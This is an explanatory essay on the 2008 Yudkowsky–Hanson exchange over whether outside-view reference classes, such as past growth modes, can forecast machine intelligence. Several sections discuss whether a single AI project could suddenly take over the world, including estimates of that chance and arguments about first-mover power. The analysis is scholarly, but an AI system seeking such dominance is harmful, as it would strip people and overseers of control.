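# The 2008 Yudkowsky–Hanson exchange on when the outside view applies

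## What the outside view is, and how Hanson applied it to AI in June 2008

The Yudkowsky–Hanson exchange of 2008 was about how to forecast the arrival and effects of machine intelligence. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who had trained as a physicist, based his forecast on past jumps in economic growth. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the nonprofit Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI), answered that past cases predict new ones well only when the same kind of process produces both. They argued on Overcoming Bias, a group blog about systematic errors in human judgment, where Hanson had been writing since November 2006. Much of the dispute concerned forecasting itself, and both men took their terms from psychology.

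Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, distinguished two ways of predicting an outcome. A forecaster who takes the inside view works through the details of the case at hand, such as the plan, the obstacles and the likely course of events. One who takes the outside view ignores those details and looks up the statistics for a reference class of similar past cases. They may then ask whether the present case is better or worse than the typical member of the class.

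Their example was a team that Daniel Kahneman had assembled in the 1970s to write a course on judgment and decision making for Israeli high schools. After about a year of work, he asked each member to write down how long a finished draft would take. Their answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. He then asked the team's curriculum expert to recall other teams that had started from scratch and reached the same stage. The expert said that about 40% of them had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years to finish. He also rated Kahneman's team slightly below average. The team carried on and finished eight years later. In a later retelling, *Beware the ‘inside view’*, Kahneman adds that nobody ever used the textbook. He also calls the accuracy of the outside forecast "surely a fluke", and claims only that a well-chosen reference class shows roughly where the answer lies.

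The team had committed the planning fallacy, which is the tendency to underestimate how long a project will take even when you know that earlier ones ran late. Kahneman and Tversky (1977) named it in *Intuitive Prediction*. A building goes up on time only if no delivery is late, no one strikes and the weather holds. Each mishap is unlikely, but many are possible. With ten independent hazards at 10% each, the chance that at least one occurs is about 65%. A planner who pictures the work going smoothly overlooks this combined risk.

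Kahneman and Tversky acknowledged that choosing the reference class is the hard part of the method. To predict a book's sales, one could look at the same author's other books, books on the same topic, or hardcover novels in general. The widest class has the most data but resembles the book least. For some problems, such as predicting the date of a cure for leukemia, they thought there were hardly any relevant statistics. As a partial remedy, they suggested comparing a different quantity. The costs of two unrelated technologies may be impossible to compare, but one can still compare the percentages by which the two projects overran their budgets.

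### The argument before 2008

Hanson and Yudkowsky had already disagreed about this on extropy-chat, a mailing list for people interested in radical technological change. *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* (Hanson, 2005), posted on 11 October 2005, summarized the psychologists' distinction and asked whether people overestimate technical change because they imagine how an innovation will come about instead of checking how long similar ones took. Yudkowsky replied that no past situation resembled AI closely enough. He wrote that an outside view needs data that are nearly independent and identically distributed, like repeated rolls of one die. Hanson thought this far too strict and proposed using the class of events that someone had predicted while insisting that nothing like them had ever happened. One could count how many came true, and how soon.

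Yudkowsky replied the next day that Hanson could not use the outside view this way. The textbook team's reference class had been obvious, but a class that someone invents after posing the question will reflect the answer they already have in mind. He asked why Hanson had not picked all predictions about technology, or all predictions by people whose names end in N. For Yudkowsky, an outside view exists where one can open a statistical paper or ask an expert what happened the last dozen times someone tried much the same thing. He considered anything looser a chosen analogy presented as statistics. Hanson wrote back within three hours that one can do statistics on any dataset, and that because detailed forecasts fail so often, "even a crude outside view is typically a big improvement". He pointed to simple linear models, which often beat expert intuition although the world is not linear.

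Both Yudkowsky and Hanson could find support in Kahneman and Tversky's work. The two psychologists held that long-term forecasts always lack directly relevant data, which favors Yudkowsky. They also observed that knowing a problem well makes it look more unusual than it is, which favors Hanson. But the linear models are weaker evidence than Hanson suggested. They do well at repeated judgments with many past cases, while he and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether a crude reference class still helps when the cases are few and remote.

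Yudkowsky accepted the outside view for everyday plans. In his post *Planning Fallacy*, he described a study in which Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it. When asked about similar work in the past, the same students said they had finished it one day before the deadline. He advised people to ask how long such projects usually take and to believe the answer, provided the project is broadly similar to a reference class of earlier ones.

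Hanson wanted to go much further. His July 2007 post, *Beware the Inside View*, begins with a 1,500-piece jigsaw puzzle. Several times he felt sure he had tried every possible piece in a gap, and was tempted to conclude that many pieces were missing or had come from another box. He overruled the feeling because so many errors in one box seemed unlikely, and in the end one piece was missing. It seemed to him that most ways of overcoming bias, and perhaps all, work like this. The post also quotes Kahneman and Lovallo at length, including their admission that the outside view is conservative and will fail to predict extreme and exceptional events. Hanson closed by asking which outside views are valid. In June 2008 he offered one for the arrival of machine intelligence.

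### The forecast from past growth

Hanson's forecast appeared in June 2008 in IEEE Spectrum's special report on the "singularity", a loose name for an abrupt break with past trends that intelligent machines might bring. In his article, *Economics Of The Singularity*, he argued that an economy normally grows at a steady exponential rate because its growth comes from countless small improvements, and no single invention changes the total much. He saw no visible effect of any particular technology on world output between 1950 and 2003. But a few very rare innovations change the growth rate itself and start a new growth mode, a long period of roughly steady exponential growth at a faster pace.

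On 20 June, in *Outside View of Singularity*, he explicitly presented this history as a reference class with "perhaps four" members, which he also called singularities. The table combines his dates with doubling times from the magazine article and from his older paper, *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998, revised 2000).

| Growth mode | Began (years ago) | What grew | Doubling time | Speed-up over previous mode |
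|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 600 million | Largest brain size | 34 million years | No estimate |
| Humans (hunting) | 2 million | Population | About 230,000 years | About 150-fold |
| Farming | 10,000 | Population and output | 900 years | About 250-fold |
| Industry | 200 | World output | 15 years | 60-fold |

Hanson concluded that if the next jump resembled the last two, growth would speed up by a factor of 60 to 250, and the world economy would double in somewhere between a week and a month. If the transition were as gradual, in relative terms, as the Industrial Revolution, output would be doubling annually within three years of the first noticeable change, and might grow a million-fold in the two years after that.

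The stated range of a week to a month does not follow from the stated numbers. Fifteen years is about 5,480 days. Dividing by 60 gives 91 days and dividing by 250 gives 22, so the forecast should be three weeks to three months. Getting from 15 years down to a week would take a speedup of nearly 800 times. The gap probably comes from the older paper, where Hanson preferred a model that combines the output of an old mode, *x*, and a new one, *y*, as (*x*ᵃ + *y*ᵃ)^(1/a). The exponent *a* sets how sharply the new mode takes over. The best fit was 2.4 for farming, a sharp switch, and 0.094 for industry, a switch so gradual that industry would not account for the larger part of the economy until 2020. On this reading, 15 years is the doubling time of an economy still in transition, and the industrial mode's own doubling time is 6.3 years. Speeding that up 60 to 250 times gives 38 to 9 days, which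 is close to the stated range.

This is a reconstruction, since Hanson did not mention the 6.3 years in the magazine, but his dates also fit it. He counted nine doublings in the hunting era, seven in the farming era and ten so far in the industrial era, which made the next transition look overdue. If the industrial era lasted 16 doublings, as brain growth did, the transition would come around 2075. Six more doublings at 15 years each would take until about 2098, so a date in the 2070s requires the doublings to speed up.

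The choice of model matters far more than this slip. In the same paper, Hanson also fitted a plain sum of four exponentials, which matched the data almost as well as his preferred model, with an average error of 1.8% against 1.7%. The preferred model gave a next doubling time of 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks, depending on which past jump repeats. The plain sum gave a range of 0.05 years (18 days) to four years. Hanson's June 1998 announcement, *Long-Run Growth Trends*, has a similarly wide range of one month to four years. He also checked what each model would have predicted from data up to 1900. The plain sum came closer to the 37-fold growth in world output over the following century, predicting 35-fold growth against the preferred model's 22-fold, although the preferred model did arrive at nearly the same doubling time for industry, 6.4 years.

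All of this rests on very few cases. The range of 60 to 250 comes from the two jumps between human economies, and counting the step from brain growth to human population makes three. Kahneman's expert could recall many teams doing nearly the same job, whereas Hanson had a handful of events separated by thousands or millions of years, the earliest of which concern a different quantity. He admitted that the earlier transitions were more speculative and that only a fool would confidently expect every pattern to continue, but he also thought it "pretty foolish to ignore the patterns we see".

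Hanson compared growth rates somewhat as the psychologists compared cost overruns instead of costs. One cannot directly compare a plow, a steam engine and a thinking machine, but one can compare the growth rates that went with them. This choice also helps explain how a conservative method produced such a startling forecast. Hanson's class contained only upheavals, whereas a class of ordinary decades would have predicted another ordinary decade. The growth figures are not enough to determine whether the next upheaval belongs in his class. That November, he would defend his categories as useful abstractions.

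The growth figures also don't show that AI would bring the next growth mode, so Hanson argued for that with ordinary economic reasoning about causes. Wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries, so an innovation that replaces human labor could transform the whole economy. Even radical nanotechnology would mainly cheapen the capital used in manufacturing, which is less than 10% of US output. Machine workers would be quicker to make than human workers are to raise and educate, and their cost would fall as fast as the cost of computing. His best guess for the first such machines was whole brain emulation, a computer model made from a scan of a particular human brain. His argument for AI was therefore an inside view, while his estimates of the next growth mode's speed and rough date came from an outside view.

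### Why a basement AI would not take over

Yudkowsky worried mainly about who would control such a transition. He thought a single AI project might improve so quickly that it left the rest of the world behind, which would make the first machine's goals enormously important. Hanson responded on 19 June in *History of Transition Inequality*, where he asked how much the first movers had gained at each earlier transition.

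By Hanson's account, the first multicellular organisms were probably a tiny lineage whose descendants came to dominate life on Earth. Early humans went through bottlenecks in which at most a few thousand individuals gave rise to everyone alive now. The first farmers did less well. In Europe, Africa and Bali, invading farmers supplied about 20–50% of the later population, and locals who had learned to farm in time supplied the rest. Western Europe had about 18% of the world's people in 1500 and has about 4% today. Hanson estimated that it gained less than 2.5-fold from starting the Industrial Revolution, even allowing for emigrants' descendants.

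This series measures descendants. Hanson conceded that Western Europeans had gained more in GDP, and a commenter objected that the inequality that mattered was in power. The objection is serious because a group can rule much of the world without outbreeding it, as the European empires did. Power is surely the more relevant measure for fears of an AI takeover, and the industrial case looks much less reassuring by that measure.

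The next day, in *Outside View of Singularity*, Hanson offered three reasons for the decline:

- Each doubling time now spans fewer generations. If the leaders keep their head start for some fixed fraction of a doubling time, they have fewer generations in which to multiply.
- Information spreads more easily. Where lineages cannot share an insight, it spreads only as its holders displace everyone else. Where others can copy it, they survive.
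- Economies depend on one another over larger areas. Britain started the Industrial Revolution but gained little relative to the rest of Western Europe, because the whole region rose together.

He expected the second and third trends to last, and concluded that the next transition would bring only moderate inequality, "nothing like a basement AI taking over the world". He acknowledged that the first trend was sensitive to changes in generation times, which is a large concession in the case of AI. Assuming 25-year generations, one doubling took about 9,000 generations in the hunting era, 36 in the farming era and less than one in the industrial era. If a program could produce an improved successor every day, a doubling time of a week to a month would contain seven to thirty generations, and the trend would reverse. The other two trends, as reasons to expect moderate inequality, depend on the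 leading project having to trade with its rivals and being unable to keep its discoveries to itself.

Hanson expected such objections and distrusted them. He wrote that people keep preferring the inside view even after a warning, partly because it lets them show off what they know. They justify it by explaining why the present case is exceptional, he said, as enthusiasts had done for the dotcom economy. He promised to hear such arguments with "a wary open mind". Yudkowsky replied the next day with *The Outside View's Domain*.

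## Yudkowsky's two June 2008 posts and the first replies

Yudkowsky wrote his reply, *The Outside View's Domain* (21 June), as a dialogue. It opens with an argument from Plato's *Phaedo* that the soul survives death. Sleeping and waking are opposites, and each comes from the other. Life and death are opposites too, so the living must come from the dead, and our souls must exist in the house of Hades. In the *Phaedo*, the listener agrees. Yudkowsky had Plato himself make the argument and invented an opponent, Phaecrinon, who objects that death and sleep are different.

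Plato answers that researchers have shown that the outside view predicts better. He says that managers of late software projects also insist their project is different, so he treats every difference Phaecrinon mentions as more special pleading. Yudkowsky later wrote that Hanson's warning against such excuses, which Plato caricatures, had "annoyed me enough to write a parable".

### Engineers, shoppers and candles

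Phaecrinon's best counterexample is engineering. Very few of the ways to put together metal, tubes and explosive fuel produce a craft that will land on the Moon, so the engineers who first managed it must have known in advance which designs would work. They had no statistics of earlier landings. Plato replies that they relied on each screw behaving as it had before. Phaecrinon grants this, since nobody builds an inside view from nothing, but says the engineers still had to calculate how a whole new machine would behave.

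Plato gives a better answer, that we trust engineers because their detailed calculations have come out right many times. Where no such record exists, he would give up modeling the internals. This is a serious position, and anyone can apply it by counting how often a given kind of calculation has succeeded. Phaecrinon responds by applying the same test to analogies. He points out that Greek philosophers who reasoned from one process to a quite different one did badly.

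Yudkowsky then explains that the outside view worked for Kahneman's textbook team because much the same process, with the same sort of delays, had produced all the earlier cases. He says they had a similar "causal generator". Christmas shopping also changes little from year to year, but someone who always finishes shopping one day before Christmas should not expect to finish a textbook one day before its deadline.

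Plato says this sounds foolish only because we already know how late textbooks run. The first person to write one might have reasoned that shoppers face traffic and crowds while an author controls the work, and so expected to finish with more time to spare. This causal reasoning is sensible but leads to the wrong answer. Phaecrinon has no direct reply.

He does get Plato to admit that analogies weaken with distance. After watching many humans sleep for eight hours, one can expect the same of another human, and less confidently of a cat. Plato adds that a poor estimate may still be the best one available. But the cat example shows that a remote reference class can be worse than none. Cats sleep roughly 12 to 16 hours a day, so someone who knew nothing and guessed half the day would have been closer than someone who used the human figure.

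Phaecrinon also offers a rival reference class for life and death, asking why life should be compared to sleep and not to a candle, which burns down, goes out and does not light again the next day. Plato finds it self-evident that life is cyclical, weak at the start and end and strong in the middle, like the sun over a day. He also warns that if people may argue about reference classes, every software manager will pick the class of projects that finished on time. The worry is reasonable, but banning such arguments would protect whoever chose a class first.

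Phaecrinon eventually sorts forecasting problems into three kinds and gives a sign for recognizing each.

| Problem | Sign | What works |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers understand every part precisely but have never built the whole, as with a first spacecraft | They routinely predict results with great precision | Inside view |
| Many people have done the same task, but nobody can calculate the details, as with a textbook | Precise prediction fails, and forecasts are usually too optimistic | Outside view |
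| The process is new, poorly understood or built differently from the things it resembles, as with death | People cannot agree which resemblances matter | Possibly nothing, or a very cautious inside view |

By these signs, AI in 2008 belonged in the bottom row, because Hanson and Yudkowsky could not agree on what to compare it with. But a determined objector can start such a dispute about anything, including a textbook, so disagreement is a less reliable sign than the existence of many earlier cases, which is harder to fake.

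For new and strange processes, Phaecrinon recommends imagining the internals, if one knows anything about them, and drawing even a tentative conclusion only when the support is "extremely lopsided". Yudkowsky named this approach in November, in *The Weak Inside View*. Phaecrinon's main reason is that people who argue about causes can find out where they disagree and eventually test it, while people with rival "self-evident" reference classes can only call each other fools.

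Plato ends the dialogue by suggesting that the two people arguing about causes may only be coming to agree on folly, and that two outside views might contradict each other and still both predict better than any inside view could. Yudkowsky leaves this unanswered. Earlier, Plato asks how well causal reasoning about unfamiliar things has done historically, and Phaecrinon can cite only engineers' prototypes, which use parts that the engineers already understand. Phaecrinon has no record of success for cases like AI, and Plato has none for analogies between such different things.

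### Simulation over similarity

Yudkowsky dropped the dialogue form in *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes*, posted the next day, 22 June. He traced his distrust of resemblance to his teens, when he used the name "simulation over similarity" for his principle that one should ask how a thing works inside instead of what it resembles. He compared surface analogies, in which people infer that two things behave alike without knowing why they should, to the magical belief that pouring water on the ground brings rain.

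Yudkowsky used the computer chip as his model of good reasoning. A chip adds because its maker understood addition well enough to prove that the transistors would carry it out, not because its beads of solder look like the beads of an abacus. The maker could explain this to someone who had never heard of an abacus, and can look for the faulty step if the chip makes 2 + 2 equal 5.

Yudkowsky allowed that things alike in some ways are often alike in others. But he thought that by the time we can rely on a resemblance, we generally have some idea why it holds. He also wrote that no law requires two things that share one property to share another. That is true, but an outside view only needs the first shared property to make the second more likely.

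Readers argued about this at length. One, posting as Unknown, held that if X and Y share a property and X has a second one, the simplest hypothesis is that Y has it too. Caledonian replied that two things can share one property and still differ in countless ways. Unknown then agreed that they are more likely to differ in some way than to match perfectly. Another reader argued, more usefully, that similar features often do come from similar causes, so a resemblance is fair evidence until one sees signs that the causes differ.

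The post ends with the outside view. Yudkowsky wrote that reasoning from resemblance fails when people apply it across different causal generators, and that it fails "with especial reliability" when the forecaster has even a slight motive in choosing the reference class. This generalizes his complaint of 2005. Plato, who wants souls to survive, is a good example of such a motive. But a motive can shape a causal story just as easily. One commenter called inside-view analysis "an invitation to bias" and worried that even if Yudkowsky could do it well, readers who followed his example would not.

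### Hanson's objections

Hanson read the dialogue as an attack on his field. He commented that it implied analyses of social transitions were no more trustworthy than Plato's analogy of death to sleep, and asked whether any social scientists still read the blog. Yudkowsky answered that one can doubt whether a trend will survive "the leap to transistor-based thought" without dismissing economics. Hanson replied that calling his concepts surface analogies was surely a kind of dismissal. Yudkowsky then appealed to the conjunction rule of probability, saying that "a deep principle times a surface analogy equals a surface analogy."

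The conjunction rule is that two claims are never more probable together than the less probable one is alone. Suppose an economist is 95% sure that a principle governs human economies, and 30% sure that if it does, it will also govern an economy of thinking machines. The probability that both are true is 28.5%, and even certainty about human economies would raise it only to 30%. Yudkowsky accepted that Hanson's principles were deep for human economies and doubted only the step to "the posthuman side". The rule is sound, but it limits only what this one argument can support, and it applies at least as strongly to a causal story about AI that depends on several steps being right.

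Hanson was blunter under the second post. He wrote that Yudkowsky's lifelong feeling and a few examples of failed analogies gave nobody else much reason to share that feeling. He said that what Yudkowsky saw as a surface similarity might be a similarity of causal structure to someone who understood the right abstractions. Hanson added that *History of Transition Inequality* had only listed a pattern, but that he had interpreted it through deeper causes the next day.

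He was right about that, because the spread of information and the dependence of economies on one another are causes. People can argue about whether those causes will operate for AI, which is the kind of argument Phaecrinon wanted. Hanson's forecast of the next growth rate is more vulnerable because he gave no comparable explanation of why the next speedup should fall within the range of the last two. So "surface analogy" fits his growth forecast much better than his inequality forecast.

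Two other comments complicate the distinction between surface and deep similarities. One recommended the work of the psychologist Dedre Gentner, who distinguishes similarities in the properties of things, in the relations between things, and in the relations among those relations, such as causes. In her experiments, children begin with properties and come to use relations and causes as they mature. The other defended the historical Plato's comparison of sleep and death, arguing that it would not have seemed superficial to people who knew nothing of neuroscience and saw a loss of consciousness in both.

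Hanson also disliked the "long Jesus-like parable" and wished that Yudkowsky had spoken plainly. Yudkowsky replied that a precise inside view, such as an aerospace engineer's, is the most reliable, followed by an outside view with many samples, and then an imprecise inside view. He admitted that he had nothing like an aerospace engineer's precision about AI.

Yudkowsky also offered a reference class of his own, to show how little would follow from it. The only event he ever compared with the dawn of self-improving AI was the appearance of the first replicators, things that copy themselves. He said this event changed the production of patterns from logarithmic to exponential growth. He thought nothing quantitative followed for AI, such as a jump from exponential growth to something else, and used the comparison only to illustrate a break with history.

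Hanson apologized if he had been unclear. He had meant only that outside views deserve as much attention as inside views and tend to get less, not that they trump them. He agreed that comparisons get harder as things differ more, but saw no "sharp edge where usefulness falls to zero". He thought two things were worth comparing if some useful abstraction covered both.

Yudkowsky then named four developments, any one of which he thought would break the analogy between the human economy and an intelligence explosion:

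- a mind that can improve every part of itself, including the parts that do the improving
- thought at the speed of transistors
- manufacturing with molecular precision
- one mind building another with motives that it specifies

Hanson answered that people have always improved their means of improvement, and that manufacturing was already slowly becoming more precise. He thought these developments would continue the old system. The growth data cannot settle this disagreement, which is about what produced the growth and whether AI would change it.

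### What would make the cases comparable

One commenter on *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes* proposed a more exact test, suggesting that an outside view rests on exchangeability. Cases are exchangeable for a forecaster who considers a given set of results equally probable in any order. Herrmann, Levinstein and Mohseni (2025), in *Chance is in the Map, not the Territory*, give the example of drawing marbles from an urn of reds and blues. Someone who thinks "red, blue, red" is as likely as "blue, red, red" can learn from the share of reds so far. Lindley and Novick (1981), in *The Role of Exchangeability in Inference*, use exchangeability to connect a population with a new individual, as an outside view does.

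Suppose the urn is very large and every mix of colors was equally likely at the start. Three of the first four marbles are red. The chance that the next one is red is (3 + 1)/(4 + 2), or about 67%. If the next marble comes from another urn, which someone filled independently, the four draws are irrelevant and the chance is 50%. If there are even odds that the second urn has the same mix as the first, the chance is about 58%.

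This supports Hanson's view that past cases become less useful gradually. It also supports Yudkowsky's low opinion of the growth forecast, because four draws from an urn that may be the wrong one barely change the estimate. And it shows that Yudkowsky asked for too much in 2005 when he wanted nearly independent data, because the draws are not independent to someone who doesn't know the urn's mix. Each draw is evidence about the next.

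Whether cases are exchangeable depends on what the forecaster knows. A commenter on *Understanding exchangeability in statistical modeling* (2022) gave the example of clinical trials. Someone who knows only that a trial comes from a certain medical database can treat it as exchangeable with every other trial there. If they learn that it is a phase 2 trial, a mid-stage test of a treatment, they should compare it only with other phase 2 trials. The commenter could understand why someone would want to add such information, but not why they would ignore the fact that the trial came from the database.

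The outside view asks people to set some of their information aside. Under the dialogue, the reader Peter de Blanc objected to this with Bayes' theorem:

P(H | D, I) ∝ P(H | I) × P(D | H, I)

Here H is a hypothesis, D is the data, I is background information, and ∝ means "is proportional to". De Blanc thought that someone taking an outside view stops at P(H | I) and ignores the last factor. But nothing determines which facts belong in D and which in I, so the same knowledge can lead to many different forecasts.

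This would be decisive for a perfect reasoner. But the textbook team knew a lot about its own project, and its forecasts would have been better without most of that knowledge. For human forecasters, the question is whether they lose more accuracy by misusing details or by ignoring them. Psychologists had measured this for essays and similar tasks, but not for events like the arrival of AI. The commenter who proposed exchangeability thought neither view had much justification for rare and complicated events.

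A software architect described a way to combine the inside and outside views. The architect's firm breaks a project into pieces until each resembles earlier work, then estimates those pieces from experience. If a piece is unlike anything they have done, the most experienced people guess and add a large margin, "like double". This works when most of the pieces are familiar, which would not be the case for the first thinking machine.

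### The neural-network example

Yudkowsky's main example of a surface analogy was the neural network, a program made of many simple connected units that loosely imitate nerve cells. He mocked builders who expected such a program to think because it was "just like the human brain". In his telling, the builder waits for intelligence to emerge, and "nothing happens. Why should it?" He wrote that the program's units resemble real neurons "the way that a ball bearing resembles a foot", and he noted that earthworms have neurons too. He argued that unless the network resembled human brains as closely as they resemble one another, expecting it to think was like building a computer in the shape of a little person and hoping it would walk.

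Neural networks now hold conversations, write software and prove mathematical theorems, although they resemble a human brain far less than one human brain resembles another. Yudkowsky was wrong to expect such designs to fail. A later commenter quoted the passage and wrote that it "has aged poorly".

Yudkowsky made a stronger claim in the same post, that no one would succeed in designing AI unless they could explain, without appealing to brains, how the algorithm would produce intelligence. Today's developers can explain how training adjusts a network to reduce its errors, but they cannot derive the network's abilities from that explanation in the way a chip's maker can prove that the chip will add. Even if training found the design and no person did, people can build such a system without the understanding that Yudkowsky considered essential. He also thought that a builder whose network failed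 could not identify what had gone wrong. In practice, researchers measured the errors and reduced them with more data, larger networks and better training.

Yudkowsky's narrower point, that resemblance to the brain alone was no reason to expect success, holds up better. The small networks of the 1980s and the huge ones of today resemble the brain in the same loose way, but only today's can do these things, so the resemblance cannot explain the difference. When readers accused him of attacking a straw man, he cited a real example, a project called Artificial Development that had received millions of dollars. He said he respected researchers who knew that gradient descent, the usual method of training a network, was good for some things and not others.

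Resemblance to the brain did give researchers a good reason to try neural networks, because brains show that huge numbers of connected cells can somehow think. A reader of Yudkowsky's follow-up post, *Failure by Analogy*, defended analogy as a way to generate guesses. Birds flap their wings and fly, so flapping wings are worth trying in a flying machine, as long as one does not assume they will work. Airplanes ended up with wings that do not flap. Wings were worth copying, but the analogy did not show which feature of them mattered, and much the same happened with neural networks.

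The example also bears on Plato's question about track records. In the dialogue, Phaecrinon had said that one should hardly dare to draw even a tentative conclusion about a new and poorly understood process. A day later, Yudkowsky drew a firm conclusion about neural networks. He started from the reasonable premise that their builders did not understand how they would produce intelligence, but his conclusion was wrong. This is only one case, and it gives Hanson little support, since he expected brain emulations to come first and his growth statistics gave no information about neural networks.

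## The second round: abstractions and causal models, November and December 2008

Before the second round began, Hanson and Yudkowsky met at a conference in Oxford, where Hanson proposed checking Yudkowsky's theory against past growth rates. Yudkowsky was surprised, because it had never occurred to him that his view of intelligence should produce numbers. He explained why in *The Weak Inside View*, posted on 18 November.

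In the post, Yudkowsky returned to Phaecrinon's three kinds of problem. He now called the engineers' precise calculation the Strong Inside View, and the cautious method for new and strange processes the Weak Inside View. Since he had only the Weak Inside View for AI, he could draw only loose conclusions. He would say that AI should speed up progress, but not that it would halve a particular doubling time.

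He also gave a clearer test for surface reasoning, which is whether a forecast extends a trend past a change in the trend's causes. His example was Moore's law, the observation that the computing power of chips doubles about every 18 months. He would not have bet against someone who, in 2008, extended the trend to 2015. But the futurist Ray Kurzweil extended it past the point where $1,000 would buy a billion times the power of a human brain. The trend had come from human engineers thinking at human speed. If better-designed minds a million times faster took over, Yudkowsky expected the pace to rise, and said he would be "downright indignant" if they made slower progress than humans. He did not say how much the pace would rise, or whether growth would stay exponential.

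On this account, the same graph can be good evidence for one forecast and poor evidence for another. Economists have a similar warning, the Lucas critique, that a statistical pattern that held under one government policy may break down when a new policy changes the behavior behind it. Yudkowsky later also used "deep" for knowledge that rules out whole classes of ideas, as thermodynamics rules out perpetual motion machines. His claim about Moore's law was already of this kind, since it ruled out an unchanged pace without predicting a new one.

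Yudkowsky wondered how often causal reasoning of this kind had beaten an extrapolated trend, and could not think of a historical case where the two had clashed. Plato had asked much the same question in the June dialogue. Yudkowsky did mention house prices, which had risen for years and then fallen without any great change in their causes. That example is a good reason to distrust trends, but it doesn't show that a causal forecast would have done better.

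### How confident they were

Yudkowsky asked Hanson how surprised he would be if his series of growth modes failed to continue. Hanson put the chance of that between 1/4 and 1/2, which he called "only one or two bits of surprise". An event with probability *p* carries log₂(1/*p*) bits of surprise, so one bit is as surprising as a coin landing heads, and two bits are as surprising as two heads in a row. Hanson's June forecast of an economy that doubles every week to a month depended on the series continuing, so he was much less confident in it than he appeared.

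Later that day, in *Setting the Stage*, Hanson listed what he and Yudkowsky agreed on. Both thought that machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century, and that long-term trends were suggestive, but not strongly. Their largest disagreement was about whether a single hand-coded AI (one programmed directly rather than copied from a brain) would go without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1%, and thought that Yudkowsky put it above 10%. Hanson was therefore much surer that no single AI would suddenly take over than that his own growth pattern would hold.

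Hanson traced their disagreement to the concepts each used. He took his mainly from economists who study growth, while Yudkowsky had developed his own, which few others had adopted or tried on other problems.

### The hammer and the hemlock

Hanson disliked having to choose between "surface analogies" and "inside views". In *Abstraction, Not Analogy*, posted on 19 November, he proposed talking about abstractions instead. An abstraction keeps some features of a thing and drops others, and Hanson judged it by how useful it was for a given purpose.

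Hanson's example was a hammer. The energy of its blow depends on its length, the mass of its head and how much energy it loses in recoil. Its length and conductivity matter when deciding whether to hold it up in a lightning storm. If the hammer has much the same texture and colors as a mask, that resemblance helps a decorator choose something for a wall, but it doesn't help anyone work out how hard the hammer is to carry around. Hanson concluded that no feature is deep or superficial in itself. He then claimed that research on innovation and growth supplies useful abstractions for thinking about machine minds, and that in those terms the arrivals of humans, farming and industry are relevantly similar.

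The hammer example supports the general point, and Yudkowsky had said something close to it about Moore's law the day before. But a decorator knows why color matters on a wall, whereas Hanson still needed a reason why the jump from farming to industry should be informative about AI.

The next day, in *Whence Your Abstractions?*, Yudkowsky (2008) asked for that reason. He wrote that putting things in one category suggests they will behave alike. He thought that to use the word "singularity" for human brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI was "very nearly to finish your thesis right there."

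Yudkowsky contrasted categories based on observed similarities with categories based on causes. Suppose Socrates is about to drink hemlock. One forecaster expects him to die because other humans have died that way. Another has never seen a poisoning but knows how organic molecules behave, and works out that the coniine in the hemlock will disrupt the junctions between his nerves and muscles. A reader called Aron thought the comparison unfair, because the first forecaster talks like a five-year-old and the second like a college graduate. He thought the real issue was how much the forecaster knows about the mechanism. That seems right. Someone who knows no chemistry should rely on the earlier deaths, and in 2008 nobody understood AI as well as a chemist understands coniine.

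Yudkowsky also used Hanson's hammer example against him. Hanson had said that how hard a hammer is to carry depends on its volume and mass. Yudkowsky replied that a thin ten-foot pin has little of either but is still a nuisance to carry. He argued that people realize this by picturing someone trying to fit the pin into a tool kit, so they are already using causal reasoning when they choose which features matter. He added that none of Hanson's examples drew a new conclusion about the hammer by grouping it with other objects, although the growth forecast did that with AI.

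Hanson replied that his abstractions were "not just some arbitrary list of prior events". Yudkowsky's own scenario involved a sudden speedup in the growth of a mostly self-contained system whose capacity depends on its knowledge. Thousands of researchers had spent decades testing concepts for such systems. This is a good reason to consult growth economics, but a weaker reason to trust Hanson's series. Economists had tested their concepts mostly on human economies, whereas the series that includes animal brains came from an unpublished paper by Hanson.

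Yudkowsky's best case for causal models was the origin of life. He argued that the first replicator resembled no earlier event, so nobody could have predicted its effects from precedent. But its atoms behaved like all other atoms, and someone who modeled them could in principle have predicted what followed. In *The First World Takeover*, he admitted that he might have expected the replicator to reach the walls of its tidal pool and stop, which shows that a forecaster can have the right causal model and still fail to work out what it implies.

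### Tested concepts and competing explanations

Hanson turned his preference for established concepts into a rule on 3 December, in *Test Near, Apply Far*. He argued that new theories are easy to invent, so people should test them where they know a lot before applying them where they know little: "Far is just the wrong place to try new things." Under this rule, someone who explains the vast empty regions of space by a new kind of matter should first look for that matter nearby.

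Yudkowsky asked how anyone could have followed this rule before humans existed and still predicted human intelligence. Hanson answered that it was hard to say what such observers would have known, and that some might not have had enough evidence to predict it decently. This is a weakness, because the rule may fail for the kind of event they were debating.

Yudkowsky's main reply came the next day in *Underconstrained Abstractions*. He argued that a concept can fit the past and still be wrong, because the same data usually fit several concepts. For example, the growth in computing power described by Moore's law might depend on time, on investment that grows even faster but has diminishing returns, or on how much thinking researchers do. All three accounts fit the same history but lead to different forecasts for a world in which researchers think much faster.

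His other example came from Hanson's own field, economics. Endogenous growth theory tries to explain technological progress rather than assume it. One version treats new ideas as combinations of old ones. If ideas are combined three at a time, *N* ideas give *N*!/(3!(*N* − 3)!) combinations, so 100 ideas give 161,700. The theory assumes that people can explore only a small fraction of the combinations, so the number of people exploring them limits growth. Yudkowsky pointed out that any formula that yields more ideas than people would fit the data equally well, so the history of growth is no evidence for this particular account of where ideas come from.

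Hanson asked what was supposed to follow from this, and whether Yudkowsky thought the whole field useless. He also questioned Yudkowsky's claim that natural selection had not run into diminishing returns on brain size. Yudkowsky's evidence was that human brains are only about four times as large as those of chimpanzees. Hanson called this "far from sufficient", and he was right, since one comparison between two species cannot establish how returns change with size.

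They then argued about whether Hanson met his own standard. Yudkowsky asked what would have happened to Moore's law if computers had been able to run human-level researchers from 1970. Hanson pointed to his 1998 paper, *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, which he called an early, crude attempt with one of the simplest models of endogenous growth. Yudkowsky read it and objected that its machine workers become cheaper but never think faster than humans. He asked how many new assumptions Hanson could add to a standard model before it became "unvetted", and whether Hanson would accept a model of faster researchers that added no more.

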